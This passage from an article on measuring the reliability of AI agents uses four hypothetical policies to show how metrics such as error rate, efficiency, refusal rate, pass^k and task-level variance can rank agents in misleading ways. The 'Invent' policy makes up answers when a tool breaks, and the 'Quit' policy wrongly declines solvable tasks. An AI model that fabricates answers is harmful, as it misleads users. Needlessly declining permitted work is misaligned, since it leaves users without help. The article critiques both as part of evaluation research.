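| Switch | 100% | 27% | 1.00 | 2.5 | 100% |

The AES column applies the published formula to the six tasks with a broken tool. (Under the zero rule that Lv and colleagues seem to have used, Quit and Invent would score 0 on the four tasks with a spare.)

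### Why the rankings reverse

Persist answers every solvable task correctly and declines both impossible ones, but Invent beats it on TER, AES and ATCL. 18 of Persist's 34 calls fail, compared with 6 of Invent's 14. Invent's chains are short because it makes only one call on each task it gets wrong.

Invent and Switch both make six failed calls. Switch has the lower TER only because it goes on to make eight more successful calls, so TER partly depends on how much work an agent does after an error. If the evaluator excused the first call to each broken tool, TER would be 35% (12 of 34) for Persist and 0% for every other policy.

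Only RR distinguishes Quit from Invent, and it can't distinguish Quit from Switch. On the four tasks with a spare, Quit wrongly declines and Invent gives a false answer. Most users would much prefer the refusal, but neither accuracy nor any of the four scores distinguishes the two responses on these tasks.

A stricter refusal test would catch Quit. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes 175 cases in which the agent should change nothing, and the agent passes only if it first completes the necessary investigation. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, passed 63.4% of these cases. When it only had to judge whether a given action should go ahead, it was right 97.7% of the time.

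The best policy also depends on how the tools fail. If the broken tools started working on the second call, Persist would complete all ten tasks, while Switch would decline two that it could have finished.

### One weighted score

Someone choosing among thirty agents can't easily compare five columns for each. A single score lets them rank the agents and gives developers a number to track between versions. Anyone choosing an agent has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses anyway, and a published formula at least lets others see the weights and object to them.

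To combine the four scores, we can put each on a scale from 0 to 1 by using 1 − TER, AES, 1.5 ÷ ATCL and RR. But weights that look reasonable can give absurd rankings. The next table shows the equally weighted averages, multiplied by 100.

| Policy | Four scores | Four scores and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | 89.3 | 81.4 |
| Switch | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| Invent | 64.3 | 61.4 |
| Persist | 50.9 | 60.7 |

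If accuracy is left out of the combined score, the agent that gives up at every fault ranks first. With accuracy included at a weight of 20%, Switch ranks first. Invent still ranks above Persist, even though Invent made up six answers and Persist gave no wrong ones. Persist would overtake Invent if accuracy had a weight of 22% and the other four scores shared the rest equally.

With equal weights, raising AES from 0.14 to 1 counts as much as raising RR from 14% to 100%, so two pointless repeats after each failure are as bad as answering most of the impossible requests. Few people would agree with that. The scaling also involves a judgement, since the 1.5 calls that earn full marks for efficiency come from policies that abandon half the solvable tasks.

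Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, publish both the parts and an average. They calculate twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, sequences of actions and costs across five runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faults, changed tool formats or reworded requests, as a share of normal accuracy |
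| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Their overall score is the average of the first three groups. They leave safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Including a safety score of 0.99 in the average would raise the overall score of most agents.

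Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choices of metrics and weights are subjective. Keeping safety as a separate requirement is still a good idea, and the same approach would work well for invented answers. A developer could set a maximum rate of invented answers and use the weighted score only to compare agents that stay within it.

### Partial credit through prefix executability

A different way to get one number is to measure how far each run goes before its first invalid call. Rezaeian and colleagues call a run's opening stretch of calls executable if the environment can carry out every call in it. Besides the all-or-nothing rate, they calculate a partial score for each run:

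Partial score = (d − 1) ÷ T

where T is the number of calls in the run and d is the position of the first rejected call. If the fourth of six calls is rejected, the score is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. A run with no rejected calls scores 1. An agent can take any valid route, so the score avoids the usual objection to grading an agent's path.

The partial score can disagree sharply with final success. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark whose tools depend on a changing environment, a GPT-5.4 agent that followed an unchecked plan succeeded on 69% of tasks and had an average partial score of 0.52. With a checked plan, it succeeded on 63% and scored 0.95. (Checking plans brought no consistent benefit on the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench.)

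But this score penalises repairs. Suppose two agents each have their fourth call rejected. One stops there and scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The other makes four more calls, completes the task and scores 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375.

An early mistake can also reduce an agent's partial score to 0, even if the agent recovers. In an example from Rezaeian and colleagues, an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number, but the tool needs the contact's identifier. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the right contact, but its partial score is 0 because its first call failed.

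All four policies in the ten-task example have an average partial score of 0.4, since the first call fails in every faulty task. They differ in recovery rate, the share of runs with a rejected call that still end well. If a correct refusal counts as ending well, the rate is 0% for Invent, 33% for Quit and 100% for the other two.

Rezaeian and colleagues combine the two kinds of success as

Final success = q × s + (1 − q) × r

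where q is the share of runs without a rejected call, s is the success rate in those runs, and r is the recovery rate. For Quit, this is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.6. Publishing q, s and r tells a reader whether an agent succeeds by avoiding errors or by repairing them, which the partial score alone can't do.

### More tasks or more runs

Three of the four policies have an RR of 100%, but RR is measured on just two tasks. An agent with a 22% chance of declining each task would still decline both about 5% of the time.

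Running the same two tasks again would help less than adding new ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of error in an average success rate. With M tasks and N runs of each,

Variance of the average = (V + W ÷ N) ÷ M

V is the variance of the true success rate across tasks. W is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. For a task with success rate p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p). More runs per task reduce only the term containing W, while more tasks reduce both terms.

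In one simulation, an agent attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeded 48% of the time. Grouping the runs by task gave a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave only 2.5 points, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

The next table applies the formula to three ways of using 400 runs, assuming, as in the simulation, that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

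| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 80 | 5 | 3.8 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would leave an error of about 6.5 points in claims about tasks in general. If a company cares only about its own fixed list of 20 tasks, repeated runs are enough.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators should compare them task by task, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests for this reason. Benchmarks with fewer tasks still need more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs on a benchmark with 500 tasks. With 100 similar tasks, the random variance between runs would be five times as large, so the same comparison would need about 45 runs.

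TER needs grouping even more, because the failed calls in a stuck run all have the same cause. A common solution is a bootstrap, in which the evaluator draws tasks at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original set, then recalculates the score. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the score would vary with a different set of tasks. Each draw must keep all of a task's runs and calls together.

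Rare events need particular care. If an agent never fails in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't prove the agent will never fail. Rezaeian and colleagues use a Wilson interval, which still works at 0% and 100%. One of their agents had a call rejected in 12 runs and recovered in none of them, and the interval for its recovery rate went up to 24%.

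If an agent has no failures in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that an agent invents answers less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 runs without an invented answer, preferably on different tasks.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators use two scores for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, they calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

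pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^5 is 56 ÷ 252, or 22%. Simply raising the success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, which is too high on average because it allows the same successful run to count more than once. Both scores are then averaged over tasks.

An agent's average success rate doesn't determine how many tasks it solves at least once in several attempts, or how many it solves every time. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so the model solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

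Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had agents attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. Opus solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times and Kimi 17.6%, so the gap between them grew from 9 points to 30. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one.

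Which score matters depends on who checks the work. A high pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test each attempt and discard failures, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended needs a high pass^k.

Training can raise a model's success per attempt without increasing the number of tasks it solves at least once. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.8-27B's success per attempt from 51.7% to 60.8% on Li and colleagues' tasks. But Milletarì and Kundu found that the versions before and after training solved almost the same number of tasks at least once in 20 attempts. The training apparently made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

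Consistency isn't always good, either. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and average this over tasks. An agent that fails a task all five times gets the maximum score of 1 for that task. Readers need the accuracy score too, because this measure keeps consistency separate from accuracy. In their tests of 15 models released over about two years, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

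Agents can also be reliable on one kind of task and inconsistent on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports the results of repeated attempts separately for analytical tasks where the agent should go ahead, change course or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent when it should go ahead than when it should stop, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. On tasks that required a change of course, 11 of the 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task. It would be useful to split the OpenAgent scores in the same way, because an agent that declines an impossible task once may invent an answer the next time.

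*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two qualities, recoverability and governability, for agents that change outside systems or keep a memory. The four OpenAgent scores don't measure governability, consistency between runs or the accuracy of an agent's confidence.

### What to state with each score

- **Unit:** whether the score counts calls, turns, runs or tasks. In PlanBench-XL, Liu and colleagues count every model response as a turn, including responses the program can't read.
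- **Denominator:** which calls or runs the evaluator divided by, with the raw counts. For a recovery rate, this means stating whether runs that never reached the fault are included.
- **Task set:** how many tasks there were, how many were solvable, and how many times the agent attempted each.
- **Fault type:** whether the fault was temporary or permanent, whether it produced an error message, and whether a spare tool existed.
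- **Runs that stop early:** how they affect the score. Toh and colleagues average the number of actions over successful runs only, but report early exits and exhausted budgets separately. Lin and colleagues count an agent's own errors as failures and report infrastructure failures separately.
- **Judge:** whether fixed rules, a language model or people made the decision, and how often a second judge agreed.

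For Persist, a full entry for TER could read: "53% (18 of 34 calls), pooled over ten tasks with one run each. Six tasks had a permanently broken tool that returned an error, and four of those had a spare tool. We used fixed rules to count every returned error, including the first. We excluded no runs."
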